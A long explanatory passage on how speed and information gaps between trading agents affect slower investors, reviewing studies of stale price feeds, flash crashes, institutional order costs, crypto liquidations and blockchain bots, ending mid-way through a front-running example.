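The two prices were identical for about 97 per cent of the shares traded. When they differed, the delay usually helped the person trading immediately. In one example, a large order bought all the Apple shares offered at $113.38, which raised the lowest asking price to $113.40. Another buyer then bought 100 shares at the old price on a private venue, saving $2 at the seller's expense. This pattern is common because buyers tend to arrive in clusters, and the later ones benefit from the outdated price.

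Over the eleven months, people trading immediately lost $1.7 million to stale public prices, while the owners of standing orders lost $14.4 million. Estimated losses for the whole US market over a year are about $25 million to $31 million for the first group and $230 million to $300 million for the second. Bartlett and McCrary also looked for signs of deliberate sniping, in which a firm buys at the stale price and sells at a higher one within a millisecond. Fewer than 4 per cent of the shares traded at favourable stale prices could have been part of such a pair, for a total profit of about $264,000. An SEC investigation had found evidence that the wholesaler Citadel Securities sometimes filled customers' orders at stale prices, but this affected 0.4 per cent of its retail orders and ended in January 2010.

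Losses of $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of trading come to about 0.04 basis points, a tenth of the London rate, mainly because the two studies measure different things. Suppose the futures price jumps in Chicago while every New Jersey exchange still displays the old share price. The public and direct feeds show the same price, so Bartlett and McCrary's method records no loss, even if a fast firm is sniping stale quotes on all the exchanges at once. The London method would record the same event as a race. Bartlett and McCrary say their results don't rule out such sniping.

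The estimate is deliberately high for the trades it covers, because it assumes that a trader could see every exchange's prices without delay, which is physically impossible, and could snipe every stale quote. But it leaves out trades at the midpoint of the spread, where many private venues match orders. It also starts only after the public feed had become faster and regulators had begun to investigate high-speed trading, so earlier losses may have been larger.

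Public complaints about unequal data feeds have therefore focused on a small part of the cost. A broker who switched from the public feed to direct feeds would protect a client's standing orders from some stale prices. But the client would still pay a spread that reflects the much larger number of races set off by news from elsewhere.

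## What happened to slower traders when speed gaps changed

The estimate that trading in London would cost 17 per cent less without speed races comes from a model. To test it, researchers need cases where the gap between fast and slow traders changed. News that sets off races also gives market makers other reasons to widen their spreads, so simply comparing busy days with quiet ones won't work. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, events that change some traders' speed for reasons unrelated to what the shares are worth. Examples include bad weather and changes in market rules, such as the Taiwan stock exchange's switch from batch auctions to continuous trading.

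### Rain between Chicago and New Jersey

Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwave signals. When a storm crosses the chain of microwave towers between Chicago and New Jersey, the firms that use the towers fall back on fibre-optic cable and lose their speed advantage. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) studied storms in 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of firms had access to the towers. According to their 2016 draft, they matched readings taken every 15 minutes from 83 weather stations along the route with trades in the 100 most active US exchange-traded funds, most of which track share indexes. The wettest tenth or so of these 15-minute intervals came in spells that lasted 49 minutes on average.

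When it rained or snowed, prices in New Jersey reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later than usual, which was exactly how much slower fibre was than microwave at the time. Adverse selection fell by up to 6.7 per cent, and the cost of trading immediately fell by up to 5.2 per cent.

The simplest sniping model doesn't predict this fall in costs. In that model, the firms would keep racing over fibre, and the sniping prize and the spread would stay the same. The fall suggests that unequal speeds among trading firms do some harm apart from the race itself. Market makers without microwave links may quote cautiously in dry weather and offer better prices when nobody is faster than they are. Alternatively, the microwave firms may start posting offers when they can no longer snipe. Shkilko and Sokolov's data don't identify traders, so they couldn't tell which of these happened or how much of the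 saving went to pension funds or individual savers.

The results held when Shkilko and Sokolov counted only rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross and where relatively few financial firms have offices. That makes it less likely that bad weather was just making traders sluggish. A second test came in the winter of 2012–13, when one microwave company stopped reserving its network for a few firms and began to sell the latest prices to anyone for a small fee. Its competitors soon did the same. From then on, rain had no measurable effect on trading costs. Costs were also lower in the three months from February 2013 than in the three months to November 2012. Many other changes could have lowered costs between those two periods, but it is hard to think of another reason for the effect of rain to vanish.

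The study covers index funds, whose prices follow Chicago futures especially closely, so the effect may be smaller for a single company's shares. Firms can also open a new speed gap after one closes. Baron (2017) reports that high-frequency firms' revenues did not fall over time, because at least one firm is always faster than the rest, however fast the market becomes.

### A faster connection in Stockholm

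In September 2012, the Stockholm stock exchange, which already offered co-location at two speeds, added a third connection for an extra fee. It cut the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20 per cent. The firms that bought it used it mostly to protect themselves, whereas the microwave firms had used their lead mostly to snipe. *Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015) uses records that show which connection each trading account had.

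The spread narrowed by 2 per cent, from 420 kronor to 412 on a trade worth 500,000 kronor (about $75,000). The trade size that the market could absorb without a price change rose by 8 per cent, from 761,000 kronor to 822,000. Market makers were the main buyers of the upgrade, and they lost less to better-informed traders afterwards. But Brogaard and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to market makers' greater ability to hold inventory. A market maker that has bought more shares than it wants usually lowers its bid to discourage further sellers. A faster one can hold a large position with less risk, so it keeps offering good prices to both buyers and sellers.

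The published study found that trading conditions improved even for traders without co-location. In the 2013 draft, Brogaard and colleagues reported that these traders also suffered more adverse selection after the upgrade. Both findings can be true, because a slow trader benefits from the narrower spread when buying immediately but is exposed to newly faster rivals when posting an offer and waiting. A pension fund's algorithm does both within a single order, so the fund could end up better or worse off.

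This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rain. The draft compares four weeks before the upgrade with four weeks after it, in 30 large shares, on an exchange that handled about 60 per cent of their trading. Between the two periods, the exchange also began to let traders change the price of an existing order without cancelling it, which could have helped market makers by itself. Brogaard and colleagues also note that Menkveld and Zoican found higher adverse selection after an earlier upgrade by the same exchange operator.

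The two experiments are still reasonably consistent. A microwave link carries news from another market, which helps a firm trade on that news before others hear it. A faster connection inside one exchange is also useful to a firm that manages hundreds of its own quotes. The effect on slower investors seems to depend on who buys the speed and how they use it, which was one of the main differences between the models.

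### From clerks to software in New York

A much larger gap opened between computers and people in 2003. Clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange had been typing in each share's best prices and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software called autoquote that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. Trading algorithms could now see what was on offer almost immediately and respond to it.

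Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, used the exchange's gradual introduction of the software. The exchange started with six large companies on 29 January, added more than 200 shares over the next two months and switched the rest on 27 May. Until then, researchers could compare shares that had the software with shares that didn't on the same day, which removes the effect of market-wide events. The 2007 draft by Hendershott and colleagues covers 1,082 shares.

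Spreads in large companies' shares narrowed, mainly because adverse selection fell. In the largest fifth of companies, the half-spread averaged 3.62 basis points, about 2 of which compensated for adverse selection. A one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading (roughly the size of a typical fluctuation) cut that compensation by about 1.2 basis points. The study found no significant effect in smaller companies, possibly because most of them switched on the last day, when few shares remained for comparison.

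Investors did not get all of the savings. Market makers' earnings per trade rose, which surprised Hendershott and colleagues, who had expected algorithms to compete those earnings away. They suggest this was because few firms had good algorithms at first. A later version of the study, quoted in the trade publication Benefits Canada, found that these earnings declined over a longer period. The losers were probably the exchange's specialists, the human market makers on the floor, whose share of trading in the largest companies fell.

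So people who wanted to buy or sell shares gained from automation even though they were slower than the machines they traded with. This is consistent with the evidence from rain. Replacing clerks with software lowered the cost of running a market, and the microwave links later gave a few machines an advantage over the others.

### Two seconds' notice

The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a survey of how American households feel about the economy, often moves share prices. From 2007, the data company Thomson Reuters had exclusive rights to distribute it. The company published the figure at 9:55 a.m. but sent it two seconds earlier to about a dozen high-speed traders, who each paid more than $6,000 a month. News coverage made the arrangement widely known in June 2013, and Thomson Reuters suspended it in July under pressure from New York's attorney general.

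*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) found that traders who received the news two seconds early caused very small losses for everyone else, even though two seconds is an enormous lead in this market. The study covered S&P 500 futures on 54 release days. In the first second of the early window, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 a second at ordinary times. Bad news lowered the price by about 10 basis points in that second and good news raised it by about 7, mostly within the first 200 milliseconds. The price had finished moving before the public received the figure. An investor who bought at 9:55 paid a price that fully reflected the news.

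Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with a survey of service companies that everyone received at the same time. After a surprise in that survey, the price moved by about 8 basis points in the first second and by another 3 over the next four, so slower traders in those four seconds were trading at out-of-date prices. When Thomson Reuters stopped the early releases of the Michigan index, the price began to react to it in the same way. While those releases lasted, the paying subscribers had apparently used up their advantage by trading against one another.

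Some slower traders must have left orders in the book during the two seconds. Hu and colleagues estimate that subscribers could have made at most $21,208 from those orders on an average release. A dozen subscriptions together cost more than three times that per month, so subscribers presumably expected to profit in other ways too. The estimate excludes losses by people whose orders to trade immediately happened to arrive while the price was moving.

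The argument that other investors weren't harmed also depends on their knowing to stay out of the market. Many did withdraw, and the number of contracts on offer near the best prices fell from 11,417 at 9:50 to 3,912 just before the early release. But traders withdrew about as much before the survey of service companies, which suggests that they were avoiding scheduled news in general rather than the early release in particular. Hu and colleagues accept that some investors may not have known about the two seconds. Those who did know could avoid the loss by waiting, which is an unusually easy defence against a faster trader.

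The number of subscribers probably mattered as well. A dozen rivals with the same information pushed the price to its new level in a fifth of a second, whereas a single subscriber could have bought slowly for the whole two seconds at prices other people didn't know were wrong.

### Large orders and the firms that trade alongside them

Unlike these experiments, *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) follows particular clients' orders from start to finish. It uses records from four large investors, including the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The records contain 5,136 orders in major Swedish shares between 2011 and early 2013. The average order was worth $2.2 million, and the investor's algorithms carried it out in 156 pieces over just over four hours. The Stockholm exchange published the names of the brokers and trading firms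 behind each trade, so van Kervel and Menkveld could see what ten of the largest high-frequency firms were doing at the same time.

When a fund began to buy, the fast firms sold to it, which Menkveld (2015) calls leaning against the wind. If the order continued for more than about seven hours, often over several days, they bought back what they had sold and then kept buying, in competition with the fund. In periods with similar market conditions but no order from the four investors, the fast firms still sold at first but didn't switch to buying later. When they did switch, they had probably worked out from the pattern of trades that a large buyer was active.

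An average order finishes before fast firms start trading alongside it. A one-standard-deviation increase in such trading was associated with $4,480 in extra costs for the fund and $850 in extra gross profit for the fast firms. The fund's extra cost is about 20 basis points of an average order, or roughly forty times the cost of speed races in London.

That comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The fast firms mostly joined a fund's orders when the fund had good reason to expect the price to rise, and the price would then have risen anyway as the fund's information spread. This would help explain why the fund's extra cost was five times the fast firms' extra profit. Van Kervel and Menkveld make no claim about cause and effect. They add that human brokers, who saw their clients' orders directly, may have found it even easier to trade alongside those orders.

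Canada provides better evidence about causes. In April 2012, its market regulator began charging traders by the number of messages they sent. High-frequency firms, which constantly revise their quotes, cut their daily messages by about 20 per cent. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) examined about 1.2 million institutional trades from shortly before and after the change.

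The fee had opposite effects on two parts of a fund's costs. The fixed part, which is mainly the spread, rose by about 3 basis points. The part that grows with the size of the order, because the fund's own buying pushes up the price, fell by about 15 per cent. Korajczyk and Murphy estimate that the two effects cancelled out for an order of about $2 million. If we assume for simplicity that the price moves in proportion to the size of the order, a $2 million order must have moved it by 20 basis points before the fee, since 15 per cent of 20 is 3. The effect on other orders is then:

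| Size of order | Price movement before the fee | Price movement after the fee | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5 basis points | 4.25 basis points | 2.25 basis points more ($112) |
| $2 million | 20 basis points | 17 basis points | none |
| $4 million | 40 basis points | 34 basis points | 3 basis points less ($1,200) |

Funds with the most profitable trading records benefited most. Their price impact fell by about 28 per cent, while the change for other funds was small. These skilled funds are an unusual kind of weaker party because they know more about the company than the fast firm does, but their orders leave signs that the fast firm can detect. Korajczyk and Murphy found that public data on recent returns and imbalances between buying and selling helped to predict when a large order was under way.

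Fast firms can compete with funds without any bad intent. A market maker that has sold shares to a fund wants to buy them back, and if the fund is still buying, the two compete for the same shares. In Canada, fast firms typically unwound 32 per cent of a position within 15 minutes while a large order was in progress, compared with 22 per cent at other times. Korajczyk and Murphy attribute the difference to what the firms learn from the order.

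The fee made messages more expensive for everyone, so it changed more than speed, and the records begin only three months before the fee. Still, the results explain how spreads can narrow while large investors complain that trading has become harder. Korajczyk and Murphy quote the investor Warren Buffett, who said in 2014 that fast trading had made big orders more expensive but that small investors had "never had it so good".

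### Small orders and the firms that want them

The same Canadian fee offers a test of Buffett's second claim. If fast traders harmed individual investors, individuals should have been better off when the fee was introduced and fast firms pulled back. Malinova, Park and Riordan found in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (2013) that they weren't. The market-wide spread rose by 9 per cent. Individuals who traded immediately paid about the same as before, and those who posted offers lost more to adverse selection. Korajczyk and Murphy report that, in a later version of the paper, individuals' trading costs rose by 0.9 basis points.

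US wholesalers go further and pay brokers for the chance to trade with individuals, and they often give those customers a slightly better price than the best public quote. In the invented order book from the beginning, the market maker sold at $50.02, a cent above the midpoint, because one buyer in five might know that the share was worth $50.06. A wholesaler that sells only to uninformed buyers can charge less. If it sells 100 shares at $50.017, the customer saves 30 cents compared with the public price. The wholesaler earns 70 cents relative to the midpoint, pays the broker 22 cents at the rate that Ally disclosed, and keeps 48 cents before its own expenses.

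The public quote is an imperfect benchmark, though, because wholesalers affect it. Suppose they take half of the uninformed buyers away from the exchange. Of every five original buyers, the informed one and two of the four uninformed ones remain. If the market maker charges h cents above the midpoint, it earns 2h from the uninformed buyers and loses 5 − h to the informed one, so it breaks even when h is 1.67 cents instead of one. A wholesaler could now charge 1.3 cents, which beats the public price but is worse than the one cent the customer would have paid if every order had gone to the exchange. Van Kervel and Menkveld mention payment for retail orders as an example of this "cream skimming", which also leaves informed investors with worse prices. The size of the effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the spread that exchanges would offer if all these orders returned.

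### Individuals who lost to algorithms in India

A trade can be a bad idea even at a good price. India has one of the world's largest markets in share options, which give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price and expire worthless if the market doesn't move far enough. In September 2024, India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, reported that 93 per cent of individuals who traded options and futures on shares had lost money over the three financial years to March 2024. Their combined losses after costs exceeded 1.8 trillion rupees, or about $21 billion.

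In the last of those years, firms trading their own money made a gross profit of 330 billion rupees and foreign investors made 280 billion, while individuals and other traders lost about 610 billion. The totals match because, before costs, every gain in derivatives is another trader's loss. Algorithms produced 96 per cent of the trading firms' profits and 97 per cent of the foreign investors'. In the following year, individuals had net losses of about 1.06 trillion rupees, and 91 per cent of them lost money, according to the regulator's July 2025 update.

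These losses are far larger than any in the studies of speed races, but speed doesn't explain all of them. Individuals paid about 500 billion rupees of the three-year total in brokerage, exchange fees and other transaction costs, which they would have owed whoever was on the other side. The study doesn't divide the rest between speed and other advantages. An algorithm can also profit by estimating an option's value more accurately, by spreading risk over thousands of positions or by never trading on a hunch. Somebody who pays 100 rupees for an option worth 80 loses 20 on average, however fast the seller's computer responded.

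Speed probably explains a small part of the losses, and skill in valuing options a larger part. Much of the rest may not come from a gap between agents, because most of these individuals chose their own bets, and a faster program would have placed the same bets sooner.

### When it pays to look weak

An individual who taps "buy" and a fund with $2 million to invest both deal with firms that are faster than their own agents. The individual gets a discount, but the fast firm may bid against the fund, because it can learn more from the fund's order. A purchase of 100 shares reveals almost nothing about where the price is going, and it is completed in an instant. The first pieces of a large order suggest that more buying will follow and that the buyer may have information about the price. A firm that recognises the pattern can profit by buying first.

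*Do High-Frequency Traders Improve your Implementation Shortfall?* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2020) describes how uninformed traders subsidise informed ones. Market makers lose money to informed traders and recover it from uninformed traders through the spread. When fast firms get better at telling the two apart, they charge the informed more and the uninformed less, so the subsidy shrinks. The Canadian fee increased the subsidy again. Savers who buy small amounts should therefore benefit when fast firms can recognise them, though a saver whose pension fund pays for research may lose some of that benefit through the fund.

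Wholesalers want a saver's business when they recognize that she knows little, because she is unlikely to cause them a loss. This lowers her price only because other firms also want her business and a public quote limits what any of them can charge. Without those protections, a seller could use the same knowledge to overcharge her, since she is unlikely to notice. In Rubinstein's model of two people bargaining alone, a party known to be slow or impatient gets a smaller share because the opponent needn't fear that a rival will make a better offer.

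## Who lost money in flash crashes

In a flash crash, prices fall steeply and mostly recover within minutes. During the fall, the firms that normally compete for an individual's order may stop bidding, and the best public bid may drop to a cent. A client whose agent sells then can lose more in one trade than speed races would cost her in a lifetime.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

US shares had been falling all day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index that trade electronically in Chicago. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

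The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, wrote the official report. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's description of the company's algorithm, which aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas, according to the report, the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

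Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it will sell 2,700, although investors don't want to buy any more than before. Something like this happened in Chicago. In the 14 seconds before the market paused, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

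These firms had never been willing to hold many contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues used account records to identify 16 very active traders who bought and sold all day without building up a large position. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than other investors bought. Most of this excess went to traders who bought futures in Chicago and sold shares or index funds in New York, and their selling carried the fall into the stock market.

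By 2:45:28, bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes and rose 6.4 per cent in the next 23, according to the 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Market makers on the stock exchanges had to quote both a buying and a selling price, but a firm that didn't want to trade could meet this requirement with a "stub quote", such as a bid of one cent, at which nobody would ordinarily trade. That afternoon the other bids ran out, and sellers' orders were filled at stub quotes. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Some buyers also got absurd prices, and at one moment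 Apple traded for almost $100,000 a share.

The mutual fund company itself lost money. Its algorithm sold only in Chicago, relying on other traders to keep the E-mini's price in line with that of the New York index fund. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) present evidence in *The flash crash* that this link broke down, which left the company dependent on buyers in one market. At the worst moment, the E-mini was on sale for over 1 per cent less than buyers in New York were bidding for the fund. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the company lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4 to 5.6 per cent of the value of the order. Part of that loss occurred because the company's agent had no minimum price and no way to sell in New York.

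### Whose trades the exchanges cancelled

After the market closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the level before the crash, as the SEC's chair told Congress that month. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, and many of the trades were based on individuals' orders. About 70 per cent of the securities were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

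The cut-off produced some odd results. Suppose four savers each sold 100 shares of a company that traded at $50 at 2:40 and returned to $50 by the end of the afternoon:

| Price received | Fall since 2:40 | Cancelled? | Seller's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | almost 100% | Yes | None |
| $19 | 62% | Yes | None |
| $21 | 58% | No | $2,900 |
| $45 | 10% | No | $500 |

The saver who sold at $21 ended up much worse off than the one who sold at a cent, whose trade was cancelled. *Flash Crash Report Raises Flags on Quasi Stock Exchanges Inside Wall Street*, a critical blog post from Wall Street on Parade, complains that small investors who lost 30 to 59 per cent had no recourse. Smaller losses were probably much more common. The CFTC and SEC found that about 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2:40 price, so nobody who sold them at their lowest price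 had the trade cancelled.

The cancellations also helped professional traders. About 70 per cent of the sales at stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 per cent in the next five minutes, were short sales, in which the seller doesn't own the shares. Some of these sellers may have been wholesalers who sold on an exchange before buying the shares from a customer, so individuals may have been behind some of the short sales.

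Buyers lost their bargains when exchanges cancelled their trades, and some could have lost more. For example, a trader might have bought 100 shares at $19 and resold them at $48 a minute later. If the exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the resale, the trader would have had to buy 100 shares at $50 to deliver them, losing $200. Traders who foresee this have a reason not to bid in the next crash, when sellers most need bids.

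### How much the fast firms contributed

In the 2014 draft of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency firms didn't cause the crash but contributed to it, at a cost to all slower traders. The published version reports only that the firms' pattern of trading did not change significantly while prices fell.

These conclusions are compatible, because the fast traders' normal pattern was aggressive. On the three days before the crash, the 16 fast traders made 34 per cent of all immediate sales, but 55 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds in a calm market, but when hardly any bids are left, it can push the price down to the next bid, and then the next. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell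 further. The slower market makers kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. The records can't show how far the price would have fallen without the fast traders.

Investigators disagree about the original cause as well. Fortune (2016) reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, contested the official account. In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. In 2016 a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on the day of the crash.

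Aldrich and colleagues doubt that this imbalance mattered much. They examined the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found that large sell orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They think the mutual fund company's order was enough to cause the crash when traders were already nervous. They also found that reports of trades in the New York index fund were arriving later and later. Prices began to recover just after the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports started to be labeled as late. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the data, or the data may have been late because trading was so heavy.

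The evidence against the sell order is stronger than that against the fast firms. For the mutual fund company's clients, how their own agent traded probably mattered more than how fast its opponents were.

### A stop-loss order filled far below its trigger

Many individuals who sold during the 2010 crash did so automatically, through stop-loss orders they had placed earlier. These are instructions to sell if the price falls to a chosen trigger. Once the price reaches the trigger, an ordinary stop-loss order becomes a market order, which sells immediately at the best price available, however low.

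These orders did more visible damage on 24 August 2015. In the first 15 minutes of trading, more than 20 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10 per cent below their previous closing price, according to the CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016). Exchange-traded funds had particular trouble. They usually trade close to the value of the shares they own, because professional traders can buy a cheap fund and sell those shares. But many shares had not yet opened for trading that morning, so nobody could be sure what the funds were worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser who had placed orders to sell after a 15 per cent fall and ended up selling about 30 per cent down.

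An invented example shows how this can happen. A saver owns 200 shares of an index fund that closed at $100, and she has a stop-loss order with a trigger of $85. Overnight the fund's holdings fall by 6 per cent, so each share of the fund is now worth $94. Few market makers are willing to bid at the opening, and the book contains only these buy orders:

| Price bid | Shares | Who sells to this bidder |
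|---|---|---|
| $85 | 100 | An investor in a hurry |
| $80 | 300 | Another customer, whose stop-loss order also had a trigger of $85 |
| $70 | 1,000 | The saver |

The first sale, at $85, triggers both stop-loss orders. The other customer's order happens to be processed first and uses up the bids at $80, so the saver's 200 shares sell at $70. She receives $14,000 for shares worth $18,800. Of her $4,800 loss, $3,000 comes from selling at $70 instead of her trigger price of $85, and $1,800 comes from the order being triggered when the fund was worth $94. Her sale may also trigger the orders of people who chose $80 or $75.

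She could have added a limit, such as an instruction not to sell below $84. Her order would then have stayed in the book, and she would still own shares worth $18,800. But a limit gives no protection in a real collapse, when the price falls below $84 and never recovers.

The bidder at $70 gained $4,800 because he, or his algorithm, had some idea of what the fund was worth. The saver's order contained only a trigger, and her broker's system had no instruction to compare the price with the value of the fund's holdings. Her loss still came from an agent gap, but the gap was in information and judgement and had little to do with speed.

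It is uncertain how much of the fall stop-loss orders caused. Shares that hadn't yet opened for trading can't fully explain the missing bids, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that morning. Of those halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80 per cent of such products had none, so a saver's loss depended heavily on which fund she owned. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* lists an end to stop-loss orders among the exchange's responses. A broker can still keep the customer's instruction on its own system and send a market order when the price reaches the trigger, so the exchange's decision didn't remove the danger.

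### A mistake at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered that figure as the number of units instead of the value. The bank's system created an order worth $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the remaining $189 billion to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the day. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings at once.

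The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The main Swedish share index briefly fell by almost 8 per cent. Citigroup lost about $48 million, or 3.4 per cent of what it sold, which is within the range estimated for the mutual fund company in 2010. In 2024, two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank about £62 million. They found that it had no control that could reject the whole order.

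Citigroup could afford better trading technology than almost any of the investors who bought the shares it sold that morning, yet it lost money to them. A capable algorithm carries out a mistaken instruction quickly and in many markets at once. Other investors lost money too. The Stockholm exchange let the trades stand, so an investor whose stop-loss order had sold at the bottom couldn't get the shares back.

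### Forced sales in crypto markets

In these cases, the principal or a broker had chosen the instruction that caused the loss. On many crypto exchanges, however, the exchange's own software can sell a client's holdings. A trader who deposits $1,000 can take a position worth $10,000. A 10 per cent fall in the coin's price would wipe out the deposit, so the software closes the position shortly before that point. This liquidation protects the exchange and the other traders to whom the client would otherwise owe money. The client can't tell the software to wait for a better price.

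On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions in about a day, belonging to some 1.6 million traders. That figure is the size of the positions, not the amount lost. If every trader had deposited a tenth of their position's value, the deposits would have totalled about $1.9 billion.

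Liquidations can trigger further liquidations. A 5 per cent fall wipes out a trader whose position is 20 times the deposit. If the forced sale of many such positions pushes the price down by another 5 per cent, it also wipes out traders whose positions are ten times their deposits, even without further bad news.

Some clients lost money because of prices on a single exchange. A token called USDe, which is designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued its customers' deposits at its own market's prices, so $10,000 of USDe counted as $6,500, and the software closed positions that the deposit had covered a few minutes earlier. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because deposits of this kind were mispriced. The payment did not cover losses from the general fall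 in prices.

Even traders who had bet correctly could be hurt. When losing traders' deposits didn't cover what they owed, some exchanges closed winning positions early. If a fund had balanced a bet on one coin rising with a bet on another falling, the exchange could close the profitable bet and leave the fund exposed to the other.

### Which of these losses a better agent could prevent

If the most extreme losses come from an instruction to sell at any price, a client can easily avoid them without being faster than anyone else. The saver in August 2015 needed only a minimum sale price, and the mutual fund company needed an algorithm that slowed down when the price fell.

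A limit order is less useful when prices fall for lack of market makers, because it prevents a sale at $70 but can't produce a buyer at $94. A client who can wait ten minutes loses nothing, but one who needs cash immediately, or whose lender is about to sell her holdings, may have to accept any price offered. No one in the E-mini market had to keep quoting, and market makers on the stock exchanges could meet their obligation with a stub quote, set too far from the market price to be meant for trading. Exchanges have since adopted price bands and trading halts, which protect clients even if their agents trade badly.

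When many agents react to the same price in the same way, a change that helps one client may fail if everyone adopts it. If the saver raises her trigger from $85 to $88, she sells before the others reach their trigger at $85. But if they all raise theirs to $88 too, she sells at the same time as everyone else again, and the chain of sales starts at a higher price. Giving every client the same excellent agent wouldn't solve this problem and might make it worse. Researchers have begun to study this possibility in simulated markets of AI traders.

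### How common such losses are

Flash crashes are rare, but several have followed the one in 2010. INSEAD Knowledge mentions one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and several in 2019. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a similar event in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, and suggest that such episodes may be part of a "new normal".

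A list like this doesn't show a typical client's risk. Investigators study crashes large enough to attract attention, so a sudden drop in one small company's shares may cause a stop-loss order to sell at a very low price and never appear in a report. Case reports also leave out the stop-loss orders that worked by selling before a permanent fall.

Even a small risk of a stop-loss order going badly wrong could matter more than the cost of speed races. The pension saver in the London example loses about $5 a year to those races, while a stop-loss order that fails as badly as the one above costs $4,800. If about one saver in a thousand lost that much each year, the average cost per saver would be roughly the same, but almost all of it would fall on a few people. Brokers could measure how often this happens by comparing the price of every triggered order with the market price an hour later.

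## Trading bots on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a shared record of payments and trades that many independent computers maintain. Anyone can connect a trading bot to it, and no company runs it and decides how to handle orders, as one does at Binance. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering* (Mizrach and Yoshida, 2025) reports that US federal regulators have so far not directly supervised blockchains. Bots on blockchains trade ahead of other people's orders every day. In 2004, market makers on the New York Stock Exchange were fined more than $240 million for trading ahead of their customers.

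### How a bot trades around an order

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, an order normally waits in the mempool, a queue of pending transactions that anyone can read, before it executes. Every 12 seconds the network adds a block of transactions to the record. Whoever assembles the block chooses the sequence of its transactions and can insert new ones. Miners used to do this, but since 2022 specialised firms called block builders have assembled most blocks and paid the network's validators to accept them. Mizrach and Yoshida found that an order's place in the queue did not help predict its place in the block.

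Much of the trading takes place in pools, which are programs that hold two assets and set the price from the amounts they hold. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, a product of 10 billion. A user pays in $2,000, so the pool now has $102,000 and must keep 10 billion ÷ 102,000, or 98,039 tokens. She receives the other 1,961.

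Because the price may change before her order executes, she also sets a tolerance. If she would receive over 2 per cent less than 1,961 tokens, the trade should fail. A bot reads all this in the queue and pays for the places just before and just after hers:

| Step | Dollars in pool afterwards | Tokens in pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bot pays $1,000 for 990 tokens | 101,000 | 99,010 |
| User pays $2,000 for 1,923 tokens | 103,000 | 97,087 |
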